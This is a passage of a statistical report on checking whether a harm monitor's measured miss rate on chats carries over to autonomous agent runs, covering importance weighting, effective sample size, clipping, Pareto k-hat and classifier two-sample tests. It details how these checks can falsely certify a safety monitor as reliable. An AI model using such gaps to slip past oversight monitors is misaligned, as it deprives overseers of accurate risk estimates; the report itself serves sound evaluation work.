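Even full overlap can be insufficient for a learner that does not know the weights. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), consider a case where no weight exceeds 2 and every input under Q has the same label, so the learner only has to find out which label it is. For instance, half of all possible inputs might have one label and half the other, with P uniform over all of them and Q uniform over just one of the halves. If inputs have no useful structure, the learner has to find an input that appears in both samples. With a trillion possible inputs, and a tolerated error and failure probability of 5% each, the theorem requires nearly 900,000 cases across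 the two samples. Long transcripts almost never repeat exactly, so a learner needs some assumption about similarity even when overlap holds.

### Accuracy on the line

Real shifts are often much more orderly than the worst case these theorems allow for. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data like its training data. They first applied a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for a newly collected version of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. A model's rank on familiar data therefore predicted its rank on the new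 data very well.

Classical theory does not predict this. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by the total variation distance, so when that distance is 1, the accuracies could differ by any amount.

However, the regularity is less useful for a safety guarantee than it looks. The line usually differs from the diagonal, so accuracy drops by an amount that depends on the shift. To draw the line for agent runs, the company would have to label some of them and measure the miss rates of several monitors on those runs.

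Under some shifts, there is no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on the original data and its accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues found one such shift in tumour detection on tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

More recent work suggests that averages hide other exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of shifted cases on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. Some of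 the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. Salaudeen and colleagues also found a reversal on about half of a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, a task much like the monitor's.

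The selection algorithm chose these subsets to make the correlation as negative as possible, so some reversal is unsurprising. But the final test used models held out from the selection, and random subsets still showed the usual positive correlation. The size of the problem varied a lot. In a dataset of object sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images.

The choice of benchmarks may partly explain the original regularity. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they omit the shifts most likely to do harm. A move from chats to an autonomous agent could easily be such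 a shift.

### Why the same data cannot confirm the assumption

Assuming smoothness, a shared best classifier or a linear trend across models rules out the harmful world, or at least its worst versions. But the harmful and harmless worlds produce the same data, so the company cannot use the data to justify ruling either out. The same is true of any other assumption that narrows the range of possible risks on uncovered cases.

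The company can still test some of these assumptions where it has labels. The monitor's miss rate is 2.2% on chats with code and 0.2% on conversations, an elevenfold difference between two kinds of chat. Any prediction for agent runs that relies on smoothness should allow for at least that much change. Even if the two rates had been equal, the company would have learned only that the miss rate was stable among chats, not that it stays the same on agent runs, where the text runs commands.

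Evidence from other systems can also help. If the developers of ten similar monitors had labelled agent runs and found only small increases in the miss rate, it would be reasonable to expect a small increase here. That expectation would depend on this case being similar to the other ten, and the 10,000 chats provide no evidence about whether it is.

The harmful world, in which every agent run does damage that the monitor misses, is far-fetched. But rejecting a miss rate of 100% still leaves open a rate of 5%, which is almost ten times the 0.52% bound the company wants to keep quoting.

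## Importance weighting and effective sample size

Where overlap holds, the company can reweight its calibration data instead of guessing about cases it has never seen. In the example of selling the chat assistant to programmers, weights of 1/3 for conversations and 7 for chats with code gave an estimated miss rate of 1.6%. Such estimates become unreliable long before overlap fails completely, so analysts use several diagnostics to detect the problem. The most common, the effective sample size (ESS), is useful for judging precision when the weights are right, but it can reach its maximum even when calibration and deployment data have nothing in common.

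### Two weighted estimates

Write Lᵢ for the loss on calibration case i and wᵢ for its weight. There are two standard ways to estimate the risk under the deployment distribution Q:

plain estimate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢLᵢ

self-normalised estimate = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The plain estimate is right on average if overlap and covariate shift hold and the weights are exact, but it can exceed 100%. For example, one missed transcript with a weight of 50,000 in a sample of 10,000 produces an estimated miss rate of at least 500%. The self-normalised estimate always lies between 0% and 100% and needs the weights only up to a common factor, but it has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that neither estimate always has the lower variance.

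In an example with ten transcripts, five have a weight of 0.1, three have a weight of 0.5, one has a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 4. The monitor missed harm in a transcript with weight 0.5 and in the transcript with weight 4, so the unweighted miss rate is 20%. The weighted losses add up to 4.5. The plain estimate divides this by the number of transcripts, 10, to give 45%, and the self-normalised estimate divides it by the total weight, 8, to give 56%. If the monitor had caught the harm in the transcript with weight 4, that one changed label would have lowered the two estimates to 5% and 6%.

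Larger samples can have the same problem. For the two Gaussians at distance D = 3, the median weight under the calibration distribution P is about 0.01, while the largest weight among 10,000 transcripts is usually several hundred or more. That transcript then counts as much as tens of thousands of transcripts with the median weight.

### Deriving the effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965) gave a formula for how much precision uneven weights cost. Suppose the losses are independent, each with variance σ², and treat the weights as fixed numbers. The variance of the self-normalised estimate is then

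σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

An ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

and this m is the ESS. For the ten transcripts, the squared weights add up to 0.05 + 0.75 + 4 + 16 = 20.8, so the ESS is 64/20.8, or about 3.1.

In a large sample, the ESS is close to n times the square of the mean weight divided by the mean of the squared weights. When overlap holds, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 1 plus the variance of the weights. That variance is called the χ² ("chi-squared") divergence of Q from P, so the ESS is close to n/(1 + χ²). For the programmers' chats, the mean squared weight is 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 49 = 5, so χ² is 4 and the 10,000 transcripts have an ESS of about 2,000.

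The derivation treats the weights as unrelated to the losses, but in practice they are usually related. Elvira and colleagues return to the underlying definition of effective sample size as the number of labelled draws from Q that would give an equally precise estimate. This number depends on where the losses occur. For the programmers' chats, it is about 1,500, because the monitor misses more often in the heavily weighted chats with code. If the two miss rates were swapped, to 2.2% for conversations and 0.2% for chats with code, it would be about 6,500. Kish's formula gives 2,000 in both cases. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) similarly compares three shifts that all have an ESS of 7/16 of the sample but differ in their actual variances. One moves deployment towards inputs with noisy outcomes, another moves it towards inputs with less noisy outcomes, and the third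 changes a feature unrelated to the errors.

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of its loss before applying the formula. For the monitor, this leaves only the 40 missed transcripts, of which 18 have a weight of 1/3 and 22 have a weight of 7. The result is 160²/1,080, or about 24. This is a much better guide to precision than 2,000, since the estimate's standard error is roughly 1/√24, or about 20%, of its value. The estimated miss rate is 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.33 percentage points and an approximate 95% upper bound of 2.1%.

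Using Kish's ESS in the rule of three would also be a mistake. Suppose the monitor had missed nothing in the 10,000 chats. Dividing 3 by the ESS of 2,000 gives a bound of 0.15% for the programmers. But if every miss occurs in chats with code and the true risk for programmers is 0.15%, the company still has a 12% chance of seeing no misses, so the bound can fail more than twice as often as the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. Multiplying the original 0.03% bound by the largest possible weight, 7, gives a valid bound of 0.21%.

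### What clipping trades away

A common response to large weights is to clip them, replacing every weight above some cap c with c. The table shows the effect on the ten transcripts.

| Cap | Sum of weights | ESS | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.1 | 45% | 56% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.1 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.9 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2% | 20% |

As the cap falls, the ESS rises to its maximum, although the company has collected no new data. At a cap of 0.1, all the weights are equal, so the self-normalised estimate is the original miss rate of 20%.

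Clipping makes the plain estimate too low on average, because losses are never negative. The size of this bias depends on the miss rate among heavily weighted inputs, which are the inputs with the fewest labels. A loss between 0 and 1 does at least limit it. Let A be the average under P of the clipped weight times the loss, and let B be the average of the clipped weight alone. The clipped weights account for a share B of deployment. The remaining share, 1 − B, could have any miss rate from 0% to 100%, so

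A ≤ risk under Q ≤ A + (1 − B).

These limits hold for exact weights even if P leaves out part of Q.

At D = 3, a cap of 10 can greatly reduce random error but may introduce a large bias. With 10,000 transcripts, the standard error of the plain estimate can be as high as 90 percentage points without the cap and is at most 1.4 points with it. The cap also raises the ESS given by the large-sample formula from about 1 to about 630. But B is only 0.35, so the capped estimate may be too low by as much as 65 points. The company cannot see this bias, as it could the random error, and more chats would not reduce it.

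Some methods raise the cap as the sample grows, so that the bias eventually disappears. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) describe a rule that sets the cap at √n times the average weight, or 100 times the average for 10,000 transcripts. They find that this rule often clips more than necessary. They also find that when the weights are very uneven, bias makes up most of the error, so the usual standard error becomes unreliable.

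When the company has to estimate the weights, it also has to work out how large they can get. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing Q with a mixture of P and Q. If the mixture is half and half, this relative ratio can never exceed 2, however large the ordinary weight is. For example, a weight of 7 becomes 1.75. The method estimates the relative ratio, clips it and converts it back into an ordinary weight. The proof that the error shrinks with more data requires overlap, a smooth relative ratio, and a finite average of the weights raised to some power above 2. If one dataset contains only chats and the other only agent runs, the overlap requirement is not met.

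Some analysts choose the cap to get the ESS they want, but an ESS chosen in advance is not evidence about overlap. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the ESS reaches a preset target. This is reasonable there because the algorithm is meant to balance two goals in interpreting a model.

### What a low ESS establishes

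If the weights are accurate, a low ESS usually means that the estimate is imprecise because a few labels determine it. It does not mean that the monitor is unsafe on the new cases. ESS can also understate an estimate's precision. Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of one Gaussian using draws from a wider one with the same centre. Over part of the range they tried, the weighted estimate was more precise than one from the same number of direct draws, although Kish's formula can never give an ESS above n, the number of draws.

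Errors in the weights can also produce a low ESS. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) examines whether responses logged from one language model configuration can be used to evaluate others. One of the configurations evaluated was a clone of the original, so every weight should have been 1 and the ESS should have been 100% of the sample. The ESS was 26% because the response probabilities used to compute the weights were unreliable.

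Squaring the weights also makes Kish's formula severe. Sanz-Alonso proposes an alternative based on KL divergence. With vᵢ for each weight's share of the total, it is

n · exp(−Σ vᵢ log(n·vᵢ)).

For the ten transcripts, this gives 4.4 instead of 3.1. It still equals n whenever the weights are equal, so it does not help with the more serious problem of falsely high values.

Kish's formula can also overstate the effective sample size when the shift is large. In another of Elvira and colleagues' experiments, where the two Gaussians had different means, it overstated the precision every time, and by more as the means moved apart. The formula never gives a value below 1, even when the variance is infinite. At D = 6, the large-sample limit of the ESS for 10,000 transcripts is about two trillionths of an observation, so a computed ESS of 3 would be far too high.

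### How a high ESS can hide half of deployment

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which nearly every diagnostic fails. P is spread evenly over N points. Q overlaps fully with P, but puts probability 1/(2N) on each of the first N − 1 points and the rest, just over a half, on the last one. The last point therefore has a weight of (N + 1)/2, and every other point has a weight of 1/2.

Now let N be a million and draw 10,000 calibration cases. There is a 99% chance that none of them is the last point. All the weights in the sample are then 1/2, so

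ESS = (10,000 × 1/2)² / (10,000 × 1/4) = 10,000.

This is the highest possible ESS, yet about half of deployment is unlike anything in the sample. If the monitor always misses harm at the last point and never misses it elsewhere, the true risk is about 50%, but the estimate is 0%, with an estimated standard error of 0. The large-sample formula, which uses the true χ² divergence, would have given an ESS of about 0.04. The company cannot calculate that value from its sample, because the sample does not include the one weight that makes the ESS so low.

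The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be close to 1. At D = 6, where overlap also holds, the average weight in a sample of 10,000 is usually below 0.2.

This check works only if the company knows the absolute scale of the weights. Self-normalising removes the scale, turning every 1/2 into a 1. Many methods of estimating weights also remove it by forcing the average to be 1. Even when the scale is known, the check can miss small gaps. In the programmers' example, the average of 10,000 weights has a standard error of 0.02, so an unseen 1% of deployment would be too small to detect reliably.

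### Full separation with a perfect score

If deployment consists only of agent runs and the calibration data contain none, every true weight is 0 and Kish's formula is undefined (0/0), which makes the failure obvious. With estimated weights, however, the formula can return its maximum, the full calibration sample size, despite the lack of overlap.

Analysts often derive weights from a classifier's estimated probability that a transcript came from deployment. Many of them clip that probability, such as to between 0.1% and 99.9%, to avoid extreme weights. If the classifier gives all 10,000 chats a probability below 0.1%, they are all clipped to 0.1%. With equal numbers of chats and agent runs in the training data, each chat then gets a weight of about 0.001. Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 10,000 and the self-normalised miss rate is 0.4%, the same rate the company measured on chats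 before weighting. A report could truthfully state that the analysts had corrected for the shift without losing precision. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it is 0.001 when it should be about 1, but not if someone had already rescaled the weights.

Less extreme versions occur in realistic simulations. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two sets of weights for applying the results of a clinical trial to a wider population. As overlap worsened, the ESS of the first set fell from 828 to 134, while that of the second fell only from 899 to 644. The second set came from a logistic model that had failed to detect the shift, so it barely corrected for it. Choosing by ESS would have favoured the second set, even though its bias was four to seven times larger and the coverage of its intervals fell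 towards 58%.

Landesberg and Narayan found something similar with language models. Smoothing their weights made them more even and raised the ESS from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but it added no relevant responses. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of model configurations correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For each new configuration, they also marked out a region containing 90% of its typical responses. Except for near-clones, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in that region.

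Resampling also produces equal weights. Some procedures draw a new sample from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then count each draw equally. Elvira and colleagues observe that the ESS is then n even if the new sample is one case copied n times.

Even an ESS of n may be too small to estimate a rare miss rate. If P and Q are identical, 10,000 transcripts have an ESS of 10,000. But if the monitor misses harm in one of every million transcripts, the standard error of the estimated miss rate is ten times the true rate.

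### Why the estimated variance can be small too

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it is also unsound to trust the weighted estimate once its variance, as estimated from the sample, is small. For any tolerance ε, there is some sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, whatever P and Q are, provided the root mean square of the loss is at most 1, which is always true for the monitor. This sample size depends only on ε, whereas the size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. The check will therefore sometimes approve an estimate far too early. The theorem establishes this only in principle, since its upper limit on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1.

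The problem also occurs at ordinary sample sizes. Chatterjee and Diaconis return to their example of 100 tosses, in which P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They use weighting to estimate the average of a constant loss of 1, so the correct answer is 1. A typical sequence from the fair coin has about 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016. A sequence with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700, but the fair coin produces 70 or more heads only once in 25,000 attempts, so the estimate from a small sample is far below 1. They drew up to a million sequences, and the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large.

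For losses that are never negative, the estimated standard error cannot exceed the estimate, because the square root of a sum of squared nonnegative numbers is never more than the sum of the numbers. If a sample lacks the cases with large weights, the estimate is too low and its standard error must be small too, so in a safety setting a falsely low risk looks precise.

### The largest weight's share

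Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight. They argue that if the sample is too small, one weight will usually make up a substantial part of the total. They suggest treating a sample as large enough when this share, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. The share is 50% for the ten transcripts and 0.07% for the programmers' chats.

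In the coin example, this diagnostic correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. It also gave sensible results on a problem from Donald Knuth about random paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid. The share was above 20% with 1,000 paths, began to get small at around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

But a company with one calibration sample can calculate the largest weight's share only once, and Vehtari and colleagues note that it varies a lot from sample to sample. The measure also fails in the million-point example that Chatterjee and Diaconis offer as a counterexample to their own proposal, because the largest of 10,000 equal weights has a share of only 0.01%.

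### The Pareto k-hat diagnostic

Vehtari and colleagues use more of the information in the large weights by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest of them (300 in a sample of 10,000). Its shape parameter, k, describes how slowly the tail thins out, and they write the estimate of k as k̂ ("k-hat"). For positive k, the mean of the weights raised to a power is finite only if the power is below 1/k. The weights therefore have a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1.

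They also replace the 300 largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve. This usually causes less bias than clipping them all to one cap, and it makes estimates usable in some cases where the variance of the raw weights is infinite. As a rule of thumb, the sample size this requires is 10^(1/(1 − k)):

- 100 cases for k = 0.5
- about 2,200 for k = 0.7
- 100,000 for k = 0.8
- 10 billion for k = 0.9

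"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" recommends distrusting the estimate if k̂ exceeds the lower of 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) and 0.7. The limit is 0.5 for 100 cases and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. Above 0.7, bias outweighs variance and the standard error is no longer a reliable measure of the error, so a larger sample does not fully solve the problem. Even at exactly 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

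A major advantage of k̂ is that it describes the weights in the sample, which can give poor estimates even when their variance is finite in theory. In one experiment, Vehtari and colleagues weighted draws from a heavy-tailed distribution to match a Gaussian in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were bounded in every case, so their variance was finite. But in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and the largest weights in a sample of 10,000 were far below it. The estimates were as poor as if the variance had been infinite, and k̂ was correspondingly high.

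For the same reason, k̂ cannot reveal a large weight if the observed tail shows no sign of it. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge Chatterjee and Diaconis's example, but call such cases artificial and report that, except with very small samples, they never encountered one in their own simulations and applications. This is reassuring for Bayesian computation, where analysts usually have formulas for both distributions and the weights tend to vary smoothly, but less so for a company whose new cases are a separate kind of activity. Agent runs resemble the isolated last point more than the far end of a smooth tail. If clipping has made all the weights equal, there is no tail from which to estimate k̂.

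### An order for the checks

The company should first run the checks that can reveal missing cases, then measure precision. If it starts with the ESS, it may see a high value and stop before running those checks. None of the checks below uses deployment labels, so none can show whether the same input now leads to a different outcome.

1. **Weights on deployment cases.** The diagnostics above use only the weights of calibration cases, but the company also has unlabelled deployment transcripts and can calculate weights for those. Beh and colleagues' condition for the weighted estimate to converge concerns exactly these weights, which must be small compared with n. In the million-point example, half of the deployment cases have a weight of 500,000, which is 50 times the sample size. This check can reveal both missing support and near-separation, as long as the estimated weights are roughly right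 and nobody has clipped them.

2. **The average raw weight.** The company should calculate this on the calibration cases before clipping or rescaling. A value far from 1 means missing cases, an inadequate sample or badly estimated weights. A value near 1 means little if the estimation method guarantees it.

3. **Balance.** The weighted chats should reproduce the averages of deployment, such as the typical length of a transcript or the share that contain code. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a formal test of whether such averages agree within a chosen tolerance, and recommends reporting the ESS beside the result. The two belong together because, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes, weights can match every chosen average and still be enormous for a few rare cases. Balance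 can expose full separation even when the ESS is perfect. If every agent run executes commands and no chat does, no set of weights can make the averages agree. But somebody has to think of including that feature.

4. **The largest share and k̂.** These show whether a few cases dominate the estimate and whether collecting more of the same data would help. Both can miss a kind of case that is absent from the sample.

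5. **ESS, with and without the loss.** If the earlier checks are satisfactory, Kish's ESS gives a rough idea of the overall cost of weighting, and the loss-specific version gives a better idea of the precision of the miss rate. With no observed misses, the loss-specific version is undefined, and the company needs a bound based on the largest possible weight.

6. **Several caps.** Finally, the company can repeat the calculation with different caps and report the range from A to A + (1 − B) for each. If the range is wide at every cap that keeps the variance tolerable, the calibration data cannot settle the question.

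When the ESS is small, *proxymate* (2026) suggests labelling some cases from the target population, narrowing the population the claim covers, or testing how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The same options make sense when any of the first three checks fails, even if the ESS is 10,000.

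## Classifier two-sample tests and estimated weights

In most of the examples so far, the company knew the exact weights. In practice it has no formula for the probability of a transcript, so it usually estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration transcripts from deployment transcripts. The classifier's accuracy is also a test of whether the two kinds of data differ. The weights become less reliable as the classifier gets better at separating them.

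### How the test works

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps. It needs no labels for harm.

1. Take equal numbers of calibration and deployment transcripts, and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source. Any classifier will do, from logistic regression to a large language model.
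4. Count how many of the held-out transcripts it classifies correctly.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of doing at least this well by chance.

If the calibration distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are identical, each guess has a 50% chance of being correct, and the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. A result of 540 correct guesses out of 1,000 then has a p-value of about 0.6%, which is good evidence of a shift.

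A permutation test does not rely on the binomial formula. The company repeatedly shuffles the source labels at random, reruns the procedure each time, and counts how often the accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. If this happens in 4 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows that the test controls false alarms for any classifier and any sample size.

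The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε, with n held-out cases and a false-alarm rate of α:

power = Φ((ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²)).

If the classifier's true accuracy is 55% and α = 5%, the test has 41% power with 200 held-out cases and 94% with 1,000. Holding back more cases leaves fewer for training, which may lower the accuracy. In one experiment, a small neural network had to distinguish conference papers on different topics, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, the test detected the difference in all 500 trials for every pair of topics.

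Kim and colleagues prove that the power of a classifier two-sample test approaches 100% as the data grow, provided the classifier's true accuracy stays a fixed amount above one half. But for two Gaussians with different means, the test's efficiency is only about 0.56 relative to the best possible test. They recommend a specialised test when analysts can specify the difference they are looking for, and a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify and the data are abundant or highly structured.

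### False alarms from leakage

Leakage occurs when the classifier can use information that helps it predict the held-out labels but would not help with new cases. Suppose the company compares two ordinary weeks, and each week's 1,000 transcripts come from 50 heavy users, drawn at random for that week from the same customers. If the company splits the data by transcript, nearly every user appears in both the training and held-out parts. A classifier that recognises writing styles could then identify the week of a held-out transcript almost perfectly, even though the same process produced both weeks.

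To avoid this, the company should put all of a user's transcripts on the same side of the split. In a permutation test, it should also shuffle the labels of whole users, since shuffling individual transcripts would break up the clusters and understate how high an accuracy chance alone can produce. The same applies to agent runs if the company cuts one long session into several transcripts. Choosing the classifier's settings by their held-out accuracy is another form of leakage.

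### From accuracy to total variation distance

If 90% of the held-out cases are chats, a classifier can be 90% accurate by always guessing "chat". Balanced accuracy, a, avoids this problem by averaging the share of calibration cases and the share of deployment cases that the classifier gets right. Let A be the set of inputs it assigns to deployment. Then

a = ½ · [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)], so Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1.

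TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and A is one event, so TV is at least 2a − 1. A balanced accuracy of 75% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.5.

This also limits the effective sample size. Suppose overlap holds, write T for the TV, and choose an event A with P(A) = u and Q(A) = u + T. The average weight within A is Q(A)/P(A), and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. Applying this inside and outside A gives

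mean squared weight ≥ (u + T)²/u + (1 − u − T)²/(1 − u) = 1 + T²/(u(1 − u)).

Since Q(A) cannot exceed 1, u is at most 1 − T. When T is at least one half, u(1 − u) is therefore at most T(1 − T), and the mean squared weight is at least 1/(1 − T). The limiting ESS fraction is one divided by the mean squared weight, so it is at most 1 − T. (For smaller T, the same argument gives a limit of 1/(1 + 4T²).)

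The true ESS fraction can be much lower than this limit. For the Gaussians at D = 3, TV is 0.87, so the limit is 13%, but the ESS fraction is 1 in 8,100.

The limit can also be exact, and the calibration data may then be usable. Suppose the company restricts the monitor to chats with code, which make up 10% of P. TV is then 0.9, and the best classifier has a balanced accuracy of 95%. Yet each of the 1,000 labelled chats with code gets a weight of 10, every other chat gets 0, and the ESS is 1,000. The company can use the 2.2% miss rate it measured on those chats. High accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate the weights, which may turn out to be fine.

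### A perfect score on 200 cases

Suppose the classifier gets all 200 held-out cases right, 100 from each source. If its true balanced accuracy were 98.5% or less, a perfect score would occur at most about 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, its balanced accuracy is therefore above 98.5%, so TV is above 0.97. Even if overlap holds, the limiting ESS is then at most 3% of the calibration sample, or 300 of the 10,000 chats.

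This is strong evidence of a large shift, but it does not prove that the supports are disjoint. The same score could arise in very different situations, shown here for the best possible classifier:

| Deployment | Unsupported mass | Chance of 200 out of 200 | Value of the 10,000 labelled chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent runs | 1 | 100% | None without further assumptions |
| Gaussian at D = 6 | 0 | 76% | Almost none, since weighting may need trillions |
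| Only one kind of chat, which is 1% of P | 0 | 37% | About 100 relevant labelled examples |

More held-out cases would narrow the range of possible accuracies, but no finite number of them could prove that the classifier's error rate is exactly zero. It is more useful to sort the calibration chats by their predicted probability of coming from deployment and read the highest-ranked ones. In the last row of the table, the company would find about 100 chats of the kind it now has to monitor. If deployment consisted only of agent runs, it would find only chats that look a little more technical than the others.

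### Why passing the test does not establish overlap

A classifier's balanced accuracy gives a lower limit on TV, and it gives an upper limit only if no other classifier could do better. In *Conformal C2ST*, Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) prove a similar result for AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. They show that TV is at most 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the best that any classifier could achieve. If the best possible AUC were 0.52, TV would be at most 0.04. If the company's own classifier scores 0.52, a better classifier might score higher, so TV could be above 0.04.

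Part of the problem is that the usual test counts only whether each prediction falls on the correct side of 50%. Suppose a classifier gives every agent run a 30% probability of coming from deployment and every chat 10%. It labels every case a chat, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, even though it scores every agent run above every chat. Bansal and colleagues instead rank each deployment case's score among the calibration scores. If the distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely, however bad the classifier is.

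They tested this on simulated gravitational lensing by trying to detect biased samples from an image model. To weaken a trained classifier, they blended its parameters with those of a randomly initialised one. With 80% random parameters, the standard test detected the bias 40% of the time, compared with 74% and 86% for two versions of the ranking test. With 95% random parameters, the rates fell to 6%, 16% and 2%, respectively. Ranking helps when a classifier is badly calibrated, but it cannot detect differences that the classifier has not learned.

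Even the best classifier can miss a small but dangerous region. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of deployment consists of agent runs and the rest matches the calibration chats, its balanced accuracy is only 50.05%. By the power formula, the company would need about six million held-out cases for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Checking specifically for executed commands needs far fewer cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 deployment transcripts contain them and none of 10,000 calibration transcripts do. If both sources were equally likely to produce such transcripts, the chance that all 10 would come from deployment would be about 1 in 1,000.

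### Turning the classifier's odds into weights

Let η(x) be the probability that a transcript x came from deployment. If the classifier's training data contain equal numbers from each source, Bayes' rule gives η(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The odds are therefore the weight:

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = q(x)/p(x) = w(x).

In the programmers' example, a chat with code has an 87.5% chance of coming from deployment, so its weight is 0.875/0.125 = 7. A conversation has a 25% chance, so its weight is 1/3. If the training data contain different numbers of calibration and deployment cases, the company has to multiply the odds by the ratio of calibration to deployment cases.

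The weights are very sensitive to errors in η when η is close to 1. Raising η from 99% to 99.9% increases the weight from 99 to 999 but does not change the classification. Most such classifiers are trained to minimise logistic loss, which for a deployment case falls by only 0.009. A classifier can therefore classify almost perfectly while its weights are wrong by a factor of ten.

When the training data are perfectly separable, the weights may not have a definite value. In logistic regression, repeatedly doubling all the coefficients then keeps reducing the loss, and each doubling squares the weights. If two chats have weights of 0.01 and 0.001, the first counts ten times as much as the second. After one doubling, the weights are 0.0001 and 0.000001, and the first counts a hundred times as much. The weights therefore depend on when training stops, or on how strongly the analyst penalises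 large coefficients. Clipping the weights, which is also common when building conformal prediction sets, makes this instability less visible but does not correct it.

### The density chasm

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even if it estimates their density ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

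They demonstrated it with two Gaussians with the same centre, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. Their classifier had the correct mathematical form and a single adjustable parameter, which they could optimise by grid search. Even so, 10,000 samples gave an estimate far from the truth. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The problem can therefore arise from limited data alone, without a bad model or a failure of optimisation.

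In experiments with more dimensions, Rhodes and colleagues found that a single classifier became severely inaccurate when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. (KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, as it is throughout this report.) The 20-nat figure is a rough guide, not a safe limit, since the KL divergence in their one-parameter example is only about 13 nats.

The estimates also tend to understate how far apart the distributions are. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to estimate the KL divergence between pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians from 100,000 samples. The estimate was 22 when the true value was 200, and 20 when the true value was 356. An estimate of 20 nats could therefore mean a true divergence of 20 or of several hundred. *Distributional Evaluation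 of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) also reports that, even for simple Gaussians, estimated density ratios can be far below the true ones where one distribution has almost no mass.

The company's weighting would usually fail well before this point. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, 10,000 calibration cases are enough only up to a KL divergence of about 9 nats. At 20 nats, the company would need around 500 million cases, even if it knew every weight exactly.

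### Intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to build a chain of intermediate distributions between P and Q. They train a classifier to compare each pair of neighbours, then multiply the estimated ratios together. All the intermediate densities cancel:

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · (p₂/p₃).

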